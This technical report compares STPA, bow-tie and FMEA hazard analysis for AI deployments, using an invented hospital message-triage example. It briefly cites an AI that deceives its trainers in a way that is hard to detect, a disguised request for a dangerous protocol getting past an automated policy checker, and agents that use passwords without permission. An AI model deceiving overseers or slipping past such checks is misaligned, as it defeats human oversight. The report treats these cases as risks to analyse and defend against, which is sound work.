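# Choosing between STPA, Bow-Tie and FMEA for Hazard Analysis of Sociotechnical AI Systems

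## What the three methods model

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm so that people can change its design or operation before it does. Three established methods are FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), bow-tie analysis and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Engineers developed them for weapons, chemical plants and aircraft, and researchers have more recently tried them on artificial intelligence. The AI deployments considered here are sociotechnical systems, which include the technology, the people and organisations that operate it, the rules they follow, and the people it affects. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to determine which patients a nurse hears from first is a sociotechnical system, but the model alone is not.

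Each method gives the analyst a different format to work in. An FMEA is a table of components, functions or process steps and the ways each can fail. A bow-tie diagram shows a single unwanted event, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. An STPA is based on a diagram of who controls what. Analysts tend to find problems that fit the format, so the choice of method partly determines which problems they find.

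### What an analysis delivers

Every hazard analysis concerns some loss. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, including injury, death, property damage, leaked information and a failed mission. This definition covers an unfair refusal of a service as well as a crash.

In each method, the analyst works out what could cause the loss and produces results that designers and managers can act on. Leveson and Thomas list safety requirements, design recommendations, test cases and leading indicators (measurements that warn of rising risk before an accident) as outputs of STPA. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the American military standard for FMEA, has contractors list the most severe failure modes and all single failure points, which are items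 whose failure stops the whole system because they have no backup. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a 2018 guide from the industry-backed Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, emphasizes operation. The bow-tie diagram records each safeguard and its owner so that staff can track the safeguard's condition for as long as the plant runs.

A hazard analysis doesn't help if it arrives late or nobody reads it. In 1980 the Department of Defense conceded that the greatest criticism of its own procedure was probably that it had done little to improve designs. It blamed bad timing and analysts who worked apart from the designers. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* describes a similar problem in process plants, where hazard reports inform the design and then sit on a shelf in a project office.

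A tester runs an AI model on a set of inputs and measures how often the output is right. Hazard analysis adds an account of what else has to be true, in the organisation and among its users, for an output to end in harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a capability score as an input to a risk model rather than its result. The score doesn't show who will use the system, against what target, or how the harm would arrive. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that machine-learning evaluators have traditionally treated accuracy on a test set as the goal, when it is only a proxy for certain risks.

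The methods also differ in timing. An STPA can begin while the system is still a concept and there is nothing to test. It does not replace testing, because an analyst can conclude that missing an urgent message matters greatly without knowing how often the model misses one. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from other industries for developers of artificial general intelligence. They recommend both bow-ties and STPA to some degree, but warn that companies need model evaluations too. They also distinguish analysing a risk from evaluating whether it is acceptable, which someone must still do after the diagram is finished.

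### The trouble with the word "hazard"

In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers have more control over hazards. For example, the designers and operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, which is the hazard, but they can't control whether the wind carries it towards a city. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants, which rules out "aircraft in flight" because aircraft are meant to fly.

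In a bow-tie, the hazard is often that sort of normal condition. CCPS defines it as an operation, activity or material with the potential to cause harm. The unwanted part comes afterwards, in the top event, when people lose control of the danger. In *Bow tie methodology description of examples*, a British government page on military flying, the hazard is two or more aircraft in the vicinity of each other, and the top event is the loss of safe separation between them. Leveson and Thomas treat that top event as a hazard in STPA, where their first example of a hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The bowtie model for assessing risk* describes a top event as an "undesired system state", which would also pass as a short definition of a hazard in STPA.

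FMEA analysts work with failures instead. A failure mode is a way in which a component, function or process step does not do what it should. "Brake failure" is a valid FMEA entry, but Leveson and Thomas name it as a mistake to avoid in a list of STPA hazards. Brake failure is one possible cause of the hazardous state, such as a vehicle being too close to an obstacle, and an analyst who starts by writing down one cause can easily overlook the others.

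The AI literature does not settle which sense of "hazard" to use. Touzet and colleagues use the word for a source of risk, and Rismani and colleagues describe hazards as sources of harm even when introducing STPA. A reader who applied that description in an STPA might list "the language model" as the hazard, and would then have no unsafe condition for the later steps to prevent. From here on, this report uses "hazard" for the system state and "source of danger" for the bow-tie sense.

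### Chains of failures and inadequate control

The methods' vocabulary reflects two accounts of how accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the older one with a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, ordinary operating pressure ruptures it, and the fragments injure someone. Each event leads to the next, so prevention means breaking the chain somewhere, perhaps with a coating on the metal, a relief valve, or a fence that keeps people away. In bow-tie terms, these are barriers, which stop a cause from producing the top event or the top event from producing a consequence.

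The psychologist James Reason pictured layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes in every slice line up. The protection added by extra barriers depends on whether they fail independently. Two independent barriers that each fail one time in ten let through one threat in a hundred. If a single condition defeats both at once, they let through one in ten, the same as one barrier. Safety engineers call such a condition a common cause. One example from CCPS is underfunded or delayed maintenance, which can weaken many barriers at once.

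The other account starts from accidents in which nothing broke. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors, legs and software all behaved as their designers had intended. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the landing. Engineers knew that the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The programmers had arranged for the software to start early, to even out the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

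On this view, safety is a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, team, organisation or program, gives commands to another part of the system and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on a process model, which is its representation of the state of what it controls. The lander's process model was wrong. Leveson and Thomas also count regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture as controls that keep a system within safe limits. In their air traffic example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control imposes a separation that no single airline would produce.

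Sources disagree about how far the two accounts conflict. Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case of inadequate control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) lists the bow-tie among tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. CCPS rejects that description of its method. It replies that barriers may operate in sequence, but the process that opens holes in them need not be linear, and a team can base a bow-tie on a control analysis. That seems right but limited, because CCPS also states in the same guide that bow-tie analysis is not a method for identifying hazards. A bow-tie can display a subtle cause that somebody has already found, but CCPS's reply does not address whether drawing one helps anybody find it.

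### Where the methods come from

FMEA is the oldest of the three. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, although Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that published histories disagree about both the year and the inventor. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, when Ford and Toyota were already using it. Under the Department of Defense's 1980 standard, the analyst divides a system into levels, supposes that an item at the lowest level fails, and traces the effect on that item, on the level above and on the whole system. An FMEA therefore models a hierarchy of parts or functions, considered one failure at a time. In many versions, analysts also multiply ratings to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide which failures to tackle first. The Department called the analysis a reliability task and excluded software from the standard. Modern FMEAs also cover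 processes, so a step such as "nurse reads the message" can have its own row, but opinion is divided on how well the method carries over to AI. Koessler and Schuett set aside techniques that began as tests of hardware reliability, and FMEA is not among the ten they selected. Touzet and colleagues include it, with an example in which the component is an AI system's alignment training and the failure mode is deceptive behaviour.

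A bow-tie models the paths into and out of one event, called the top event, and the barriers on those paths. It joins two older diagrams, a fault tree, which traces the event back to its causes, and an event tree, which follows it forward to its outcomes. CCPS requires each barrier to be effective, independent of the others and open to audit, and a barrier on the left-hand side must be able to stop its threat on its own. The method came from the chemical industry and is usually traced to 1979 lecture notes from the University of Queensland. However, *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), reports that David Gill of the British company ICI was presenting it on an internal course in 1975. That date rests on one colleague's memory, but the history also explains the link to Queensland, since Gill's paper formed part of the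 1979 notes, which the university's staff received only in 2007. According to Pilkington, bow-ties were not widely used for major hazards until after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, and Shell, which paid for research at Leiden and Manchester, was the first large company to adopt them.

STPA is the newest of the three methods. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT set out in the early 2000s. Engineers first used the underlying systems theory on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, where studying the parts separately gave a misleading picture of the whole. In STPA, the analyst diagrams a control structure, which consists of controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, and searches it for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Rismani and colleagues point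 out that the process does not focus on failures or on how likely a risk is. Touzet and colleagues sketch the release pipeline of a large language model, with an automated policy checker and a human policy team as controllers. In their example, the checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late.

### The hospital example

A single deployment serves to illustrate all three methods in what follows. It is invented, and so are its figures. A hospital network receives 10,000 messages a week from patients, 200 of them urgent. A language model scores each message and flags those above a threshold for a nurse to read within an hour. The rest wait up to two days. In a normal week the numbers look like this:

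| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, for reading within an hour | 194 | 406 | 600 |
| Not flagged, waiting up to two days | 6 | 9,394 | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 97% of the urgent messages but also raises 406 false alarms. It leaves six urgent messages a week in the slow queue, or about 312 a year. It sorts 9,588 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 95.9%. A program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate and leave all 200 urgent patients waiting.

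Much of the outcome depends on people outside the model. A vendor updates the model, and a safety board at the hospital sets the threshold that determines how cautiously it flags messages. The nurses can read 1,000 flagged messages a week on time, 400 more than they now receive.

The loss to prevent is harm to a patient from delayed care. An STPA analyst might state the hazard as "an urgent message goes unread for more than an hour". The same statement could be the top event of a bow-tie, where the source of danger would be the practice of accepting reports of urgent symptoms by written message. In an FMEA, one failure mode would be the model failing to flag an urgent message.

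Now suppose the vendor issues an update, and at the same threshold the new version flags 1,300 messages a week, including all 200 urgent ones. On a test of the model, the share of urgent messages caught rises from 97% to 100%. The nurses can still read only 1,000 a week on time. If the urgent messages are spread evenly among the flagged ones, about 46 of them (200 × 300 ÷ 1,300) now wait more than an hour, compared with six before, though probably not for as long as two days. This happens even though the model has missed no urgent messages and the nurses are working at the planned rate. An analyst could record the problem as a late reading step in an FMEA, as a workload cause in a bow-tie, or in an STPA as an update that the vendor issues without knowing how many messages the nurses can handle.

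## Carrying out an FMEA on an AI deployment

A team carrying out an FMEA fills in a table with one row for each failure, its causes and its effects. The order of work varies little between industries. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) summarises the car industry's version, which has seven steps. The team plans the analysis and sets its boundaries, divides the product or process into parts, states what each part is for, works out how each could fail, rates the risks, chooses improvements and documents the result. German and American carmakers agreed on this version in a joint 2019 handbook. Before that, suppliers often had to prepare separate FMEAs for different customers.

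*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) advises drawing the team from several departments. The team can start from an older FMEA but should rate the failures afresh. At the hospital, a nurse who works through the queue, an engineer from the vendor and a medical interpreter would each know of failures that the others don't. Ratings copied from another hospital would reflect that hospital's staffing levels.

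### Components or process steps

A team can divide a deployment into components or into the steps of a process, and it will find different failures each way. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, did both for a text-to-image product. The components were a filter on the user's request, the image model and a filter on the finished image. The process was preparing the training data, which had six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records and non-English text. For each filter, they asked whether it could fail completely, work only partly or remove too much.

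The inside of the model is a poor place to start dividing the system into parts. In a car, an analyst can suppose that a brake hose leaks and work out what follows, because an engineer chose the hose to do one job. A neural network has no part whose job is to recognise chest pain. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights together, the same weights contribute to many outputs, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast with conventional software, where people write explicit rules for each decision.

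An analyst can still treat the model as a single component and, without looking inside it, describe a function for each kind of input. The hospital's model has to flag urgent messages that name a symptom, those that only hint at one, and those that have been translated. It could do well on one kind and badly on another.

Schmitt and colleagues instead analyse how people make the model. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback after release, and use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to identify possible failures. In the data preparation step, they use "missing" to identify poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. They suggest a standard data-cleaning procedure as the remedy. In the validation step, an unrepresentative test set can make the model look more reliable than it is. A vendor could use this table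 almost unchanged. It would help the hospital less, because none of the eleven steps covers the work of the people who act on the model's output, although the last includes collecting their feedback.

### Filling in the rows

Suppose the hospital chooses components. Besides the model, it has a program that translates messages into English before the model scores them, and a screen that shows nurses the queue of flagged messages.

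The team describes each component's function specifically enough to show the different ways it could fail. "Process messages" is too vague, but "Flag every urgent message as it arrives" lets the team see that the model could miss an urgent message, flag it late, or flag so many other messages that nurses can't get to it.

The team next traces the effects upwards level by level, as in the military standard of 1980. Suppose a patient writes that the bleeding has not stopped, and the translation program renders this as "the bleeding has stopped". At the next level up, the model scores the message as routine. At the level of the whole service, the patient waits up to two days. The mistranslation is both a failure mode of the translation program and a cause of the model missing an urgent message, so the team needs to decide which component a row covers before filling it in.

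The last column before the scores lists existing checks. A check should count only if it works in time. A nurse who opens an unflagged message after two days discovers that it was urgent too late to prevent the delay.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Labels an urgent message routine | Patient waits up to two days | Patient's wording is rare in the training data | Nurses read a small daily sample of unflagged messages |
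| Translation program | Drops a negation | Model and nurse both read a false statement | Long or informal sentence | None until someone speaks to the patient |
| Queue display | Goes blank | Nurses cannot see flagged messages | Server outage | Nurses notice and ask for a printed list |

A language model can draft rows like these. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a 2025 review, credits such models with speeding up the writing and suggesting failures. It also lists inconsistent scoring among their limitations and calls for people to validate the results. It makes sense for the model to propose failures and the team to score them.

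### Scoring the failures

The team rates each row on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how hard the failure is to catch, so a 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

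The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and a higher number means a higher priority. The last column below shows what happens if the team reverses the detection scale by mistake.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | RPN with detection reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message labelled routine | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 | 144 |
| Translation drops a negation | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | 54 |
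| Queue display outage | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 | 189 |

The occurrence scores depend on what the team counts. Suppose that on the hospital's scale a failure scores 2 if it affects at least one message in 100,000, 3 from one in 25,000, 4 from one in 2,500, 5 from one in 500 and 6 from one in 100. (For equipment such as the display, a 3 means an outage every one to three years.) In every 10,000 messages, the model misses six urgent ones, or one in 1,667, which scores 4. But only 200 of the 10,000 messages are urgent, so the model misses one urgent message in 33. Counted that way, the failure scores 6 and its RPN rises from 252 to 378. Either count is defensible, but a team that uses one for some rows and the other for the rest will get a meaningless ranking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly notes that the count of AI failures in incident reports can be converted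 to a rate only if somebody also records how much the system was used, in units such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to software tools.

### Reversing the detection scale

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect, but the scale is easy to reverse because a high score sounds good. If the team gives 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect, the hospital's detection scores of 7, 8 and 2 become 4, 3 and 9. The display outage then ranks first, although every nurse in the room would notice it, and the dropped negation ranks last.

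Some published descriptions of FMEA reverse the detection scale. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) use a five-point scale on which 1 means a 0 to 19% chance that current controls will detect the cause and 5 means an 80 to 100% chance. They then multiply the score into an RPN with a maximum of 125. In their interview study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues also list detection from least to most likely and say that a higher RPN means higher risk. Their later *Beyond the ML Model* gives the scale in the correct order. Barsalou's prose also reverses the scale, but the worked examples in the same article use a 2 for excellent detection. A reversed description doesn't prove that anyone scored a failure wrongly, but readers who follow the printed instructions will score detection backwards.

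Verbal ratings can also be misread. In Touzet and colleagues' example of an AI system that learns to deceive its trainers, the rating for detection is "extremely low". This refers to the chance of catching the deception, so the score should be a 9 or 10. Entering a 1 would wrongly lower the RPN of a failure that is hard to detect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, a 2025 comparison, defines the score as the difficulty of detecting the cause or failure mode, and "difficulty of detection" would be a safer column heading. A team can also test its scale on an obvious failure, such as the blank screen, which should get a low score.

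### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Multiplying the scores is questionable even with the scale the right way round, because the scores are ordinal. They rank failures without measuring the distance between them. The hospital's model misses about 312 urgent messages a year, while a translation error that affects one message in 100,000 would happen about five times a year. The first failure is about 60 times as frequent, but its occurrence score is only twice as high. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), an FMEA of safety checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that its occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience.

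Multiplying the scores can also rank a potentially deadly failure below a moderate one. Scores of 10, 2 and 2 give an RPN of 40, while scores of 4, 4 and 4 give 64. Similarly, in the data-filtering table from *Beyond the ML Model*, a complete failure to filter out sensitive records scores 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, while a filter that removes too much, leaving too small a training set, scores 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. Some FMEA users already guarded against this. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

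The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with tables of Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The team still gives three scores, but looks up the combination in a table to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity has the most influence on the result and detection the least. In one of Barsalou's examples, scores of 10, 6 and 2 and scores of 2, 6 and 10 both give an RPN of 120, but the first combination is High and the second Low. For a High, the team must either improve the design or process or write down a strong justification for not doing so. A Medium should also get an action or a justification, while a Low requires neither. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard for vehicles, also introduced Action Priority, though Barsalou notes that it still allows the RPN.

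For the hospital, the missed urgent message and the dropped negation are both High, and the display outage is Low. This seems better than the RPN ranking, which put the dropped negation much lower even though that error misleads the nurse as well as the model.

Action Priority only partly solves the problem of the deadly but rare failure. The handbook's table gives a Low priority both to a deadly failure rated 10, 2, 2 (severity, occurrence, detection) and to a moderate one rated 4, 4, 4. The moderate failure no longer comes first, but the two now rank equally, and the team may do nothing about the deadly one. This is a good reason to keep the old rule about severities of 9 and 10 alongside the new tables, particularly for AI, where a team may have little evidence that a failure is rare and easy to catch.

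Switching from RPN to Action Priority does not necessarily create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared Action Priority with a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. Acting on every High and Medium did not change the number of actions, and acting only on the Highs reduced it. But simulated scores may not resemble those of a real FMEA, and Barsalou also advises against fixed RPN thresholds like this one, based on a review of the literature.

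### Acting on the result

After choosing an improvement, the team scores the row again. Suppose the hospital's safety board lowers the threshold so that the model flags 900 messages a week instead of 600 and misses two urgent ones instead of six. Two misses in 10,000 messages score 3 for occurrence. The RPN falls by a quarter, from 252 to 189, although misses have fallen by two thirds. The Action Priority is still High, so the team has to find a further improvement or justify stopping. Having a second person read the unflagged messages might lower the detection score, but only if they do so within the hour.

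The new threshold has a side effect that a row-by-row analysis can easily miss. Nurses can read 1,000 flagged messages a week on time, or 700 if two of them are off sick. Before the change, the model flagged only 600, so the team might have concluded that these absences would not make any patient wait longer. The lower threshold raises the number flagged to 900, which also looks harmless by itself because it is below 1,000. But in a week with two absences, 200 of those messages wait too long. If urgent messages are as likely to be late as the others, about 44 of the late ones are urgent (198 × 200 ÷ 900).

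Sulaman and colleagues describe the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA. They suggest adding a fault tree, which can show that two causes produce a failure only in combination. Whenever an improvement uses up some of a shared resource, such as the nurses' time, it's more practical to recheck the rows that share it than to add combinations of failures to the FMEA. A table with 50 failures has 1,225 possible pairs, and most would be of no interest.

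AI systems can also cause harm when no component seems to have failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. They also cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes the shared model a common cause. An FMEA with a separate row for each agent would not reveal this common cause unless somebody added a row for the model.

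### Versions for software, fairness and AI agents

Engineers had to adapt the method for software, which does not wear out. As Sulaman and colleagues explain, software tends to behave incorrectly rather than break, so analysts doing a software FMEA look for causes such as coding defects, mismatched interfaces and missed deadlines. They also consider a component's complexity when they estimate how often it will fail. Another variant, which Grunske and colleagues published in 2007, uses failure rates to check whether each failure happens more often than the system can tolerate. This would suit the hospital's model well, because the hospital could set a limit of, say, two missed urgent messages a week and compare the count with it, without turning the count into a score.

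Other researchers have extended FMEA to social harms. Koessler and Schuett credit Raji and colleagues (2020) and Li and Chignell (2022) with adapting it to AI; the first used it in internal audits and the second to look for unfairness. The basic change is to ask who a function fails for. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 200 urgent messages each week come through translation, and three of the six misses are among them. The model then misses 15% of translated urgent messages and under 2% of the rest. This difference doesn't show in the overall figure of 3%, or in a single row for "urgent message labelled routine". If translated messages have a separate row, the difference can be scored and assigned to someone to deal with.

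Schmitt and colleagues' table for machine learning kept the usual scoring. Their follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports that the traditional criteria were ambiguous when teams applied them to model development, and introduces new ones for all three scores. It also adds two stages, illustrated with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. One covers how developers construct the correct answers or rewards that a model learns from. The other comes before all the rest, and in it the team defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system. This addition suggests that a team cannot tell which failures matter from a list of development steps alone, and first needs to know what harm the finished system could do.

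For AI agents, which use software tools and take actions on their own, Pan and colleagues propose a version of FMEA with four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network and governance around it. For example, retrying without limit is a failure in the loop, while using a password without permission is a failure of conduct. Their table gives causes, warning signs and controls for twelve kinds of failure. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and ambiguous instructions, the warning signs include an attempt to delete something, and the controls include a separate program that must approve each action. The table has no scores, so a team would have to add its own for its deployment.

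FMEA can also help after release, when monitoring software produces more alarms than people can investigate. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson et al., 2026) tested this on an early-stage AI system for auditing, using 220 runs on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. The paper's scheme rates each alarm by severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system the failure affects and for how long). It leaves out FMEA's usual detection rating, which makes sense when an alarm has already gone off. Fixed rules sent 243 critical alarms to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking.

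That would save a lot of work, but the results with planted errors call for caution. The monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Ranking alarms doesn't help with failures that raise no alarm, such as an urgent message that the hospital's model labels routine. Unless that message falls within the daily sample, nobody looks at it until its turn comes in the slow queue.

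## Drawing a bow-tie for one unwanted event

A bow-tie puts one event at the centre, such as the missed urgent message that is one row among many in the hospital's FMEA. *Process Approach to Drinking Water Quality Risk Assessment Using Bowtie Analysis* (Merrett, Horng and Chen, 2019) divides the work into eight steps. The team names the source of danger and the top event, then adds the causes, the consequences, preventive barriers on the left and recovery barriers on the right. In the last two steps, the team adds the conditions that weaken each barrier and the measures against those conditions.

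Merrett and colleagues took their causes from a separate table of hazards and from brainstorming, and the hospital can take many of its causes from the FMEA.

### Choosing the event and its causes

The hospital's source of danger is still the reporting of urgent symptoms by written message. The top event is "an urgent message sits in the routine queue for over an hour". In *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) describe a top event as the "oh no" moment, when things start to go wrong but the worst has not yet happened. In *Human factors in barrier thinking in Healthcare*, McLeod (2019) warns against placing the event too far to the right. If the hospital chose "a patient is harmed by delay" as the top event, the diagram would have no room for recovery barriers.

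The wording also determines what the diagram leaves out. After the vendor's update, about 46 urgent messages a week waited too long, but the model had flagged all of them, so none was in the routine queue and this bow-tie would not include them. A broader top event, "an urgent message goes unread for more than an hour", would include them, but it would mix two problems that need different barriers. A second look at unflagged messages doesn't help a patient whose message is stuck behind a thousand other flagged ones. The narrower event makes a clearer diagram, but the hospital would need a second one for the flagged queue.

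Bow-tie texts call the causes "threats". According to Manton and colleagues, a threat must be able to produce the top event if nothing stops it. They reject "operator error" as too vague to design a barrier against. In their example of an overflowing fuel tank, the threat is instead more petrol flowing in than the tank has room for. "AI error" would be just as vague at the hospital. Two better threats are a patient describing an urgent symptom in vague words and the translation program changing the meaning of a message. In both cases, the model gives the message a low score and the message goes into the routine queue.

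### What counts as a barrier

CCPS requires barriers to be effective, independent and auditable. To pass its practical test, an active barrier must also detect the problem, decide what to do and act on that decision. A passive barrier, such as a wall around a fuel tank, works by being there.

Training fails this test because it doesn't find an urgent message or move it to the right queue, although it makes a nurse better at doing both. A policy that nurses must check unflagged messages also fails, because it has no effect on a shift when nobody checks. The check is the barrier, and the training and policy help to keep it reliable. CCPS allows a team to show this kind of support beside a critical barrier, but advises leaving general training and auditing programmes to the organisation's management system because they would clutter every line of the diagram.

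Part of a barrier doesn't count as a barrier either. CCPS gives the example of an emergency valve, which can't stop anything without a sensor and a controller to close it. The hospital might send an automatic reply that tells patients to phone if they get worse. The reply becomes a barrier only if someone answers the phone and can arrange care.

These rules keep the diagram short. CCPS reproduces a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right, and warns that such a diagram can lead managers to believe an accident is impossible. Under its rules, a cause typically has one to five barriers.

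The small daily sample in the hospital's FMEA is too slow to qualify. Even with hourly sampling, nurses would have to read a random 40% of the routine queue, or 3,760 messages a week, to catch 40% of the missed messages. Suppose a nurse instead reads the new unflagged messages each hour from patients whose records show recent surgery or serious illness. This targeted spot check could catch 40% with much less reading, and it does not rely on the model's scores.

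| Barrier | What it does | What weakens it | Measure against that weakness | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule (left) | Searches unflagged messages for terms such as "chest pain" and moves matches to the nurses' urgent queue | Patients use words that are not on the list | Monthly review of missed messages | Clinical software lead |
| Spot check (left) | Nurse reads messages from high-risk patients and moves urgent ones | Manager reassigns the nurse on busy days | Minimum staffing for the check | Nurse manager |
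| Patient phones (right) | Patient notices worsening symptoms and calls a staffed line | Patient does not understand the automatic reply | Reply in the patient's language | Head of the phone service |
| Late call-back (right) | Nurse reaches the message in the routine queue and arranges immediate care | Backlog in the routine queue | Alert when the backlog grows | Nurse manager |

### Looking after the barriers

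McLeod's first criterion for a good barrier is ownership, meaning that somebody knows they are responsible for it. Calling something a barrier also commits the organisation to spending time maintaining it. In the hospital's table, the nurse manager owns two barriers, so both could decline if that one person is overstretched.

CCPS calls conditions that weaken a barrier "degradation factors", and older texts call them "escalation factors". Manton and colleagues classify most human error this way. In their tank example, an operator who ignores an alarm defeats a barrier against the excess flow rather than causing it.

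A team that wants to study one weakness closely can give it its own bow-tie. In Manton and colleagues' method, the failure of the barrier becomes the new top event, and the weakening condition its cause. For the hospital, the new top event would be "nobody carries out the hourly spot check", with a surge of flagged messages as one cause. The team could repeat this for the staffing rule that protects the spot check, but Manton and colleagues expect diminishing returns from further levels.

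Once the service is running, the diagram can show each barrier's condition. CCPS suggests green for a working barrier, yellow for a partly working one, red for one that is missing or ineffective, and white for one with no current data. It advises against numerical scores because they take a lot of time and people can manipulate them. It also separates a barrier's condition from its strength. For example, the keyword rule could be green because it runs perfectly, yet catch only half of the messages it should.

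CCPS lists five questions for review meetings: whether the demands on the barriers have changed, what condition the barriers are in, whether it is safe to continue, whether the operation needs temporary measures and how managers will prioritise lasting repairs. A vendor's update should prompt the first question even if every barrier is green.

### Multiplying through the barriers

Merrett and colleagues call the left half of a bow-tie a simplified fault tree. Any one cause can produce the top event, but only if every barrier on its line fails. Unlike a full fault tree, the left half cannot show two causes that produce the top event only in combination. The right half is an event tree, where the path splits at each recovery barrier depending on whether the barrier works.

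This structure allows the team to estimate how often the top event happens:

frequency of top event = frequency of cause × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails × …

If there are several causes, the team does this multiplication for each and adds the results. It then continues multiplying through the recovery barriers to each consequence.

At the hospital, the model misses six urgent messages a week. The keyword rule catches half of them, leaving three. The spot check catches 40% of those, leaving 1.8 a week that wait more than an hour. Suppose 75% of these patients phone in time and the late call-back reaches 80% of the others in time. Together the two recovery barriers protect 95% of these patients, so a patient comes to harm about once every 11 weeks.

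| Per week | Rule catches half | Rule catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages the model misses | 6 | 6 |
| Left after the keyword rule | 3 | 5.4 |
| Left after the spot check (top event) | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Left after patients phone | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Left after the late call-back (harm) | 0.09 | 0.162 |
| Average time between harms | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021) applied the same arithmetic to a simulated self-driving car. The causes were pedestrians and other vehicles in the road, and the top event was approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. The neural network that drove the car was the preventive barrier, and an automatic emergency brake was the recovery barrier.

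The hospital could also treat its model as a barrier. The cause would then be the arrival of 200 urgent messages a week, and the model would fail on 3% of them, giving the same six misses. This version is useful because it prompts the team to ask whether the next barrier is independent of the model. Hartsell and colleagues state that the multiplication is valid only if the barriers share no failure modes and the success of one doesn't depend on the outcome of another.

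### When two barriers miss the same messages

The second column of figures shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose the hospital tested the keyword rule on all 200 urgent messages in a week and it caught 100 of them. The rule's catch rate for urgent messages overall is then 50%, but the model had already flagged nearly all of those 100. The rule matters only for the six messages that the model missed, and those are mostly vague messages that contain none of the keywords. If the rule catches only 10% of them, 3.24 urgent messages a week wait too long instead of 1.8, and a patient comes to harm about every six weeks.

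Vague wording is a common cause of failure here, since it defeats both barriers. The remedy is to test each barrier on the cases that get past the one before it. Nurses at the hospital eventually read every message in the routine queue, so the team can collect the model's misses and run the rule on them. For small samples, Hartsell and colleagues use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of failure as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). If the rule fails on 45 of 50 missed messages, the estimate is 46 ÷ 52, or 88%. Adding the 1 and the 2 prevents a team from concluding, after a few successes, that a barrier never fails.

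The same problem arises when one AI model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

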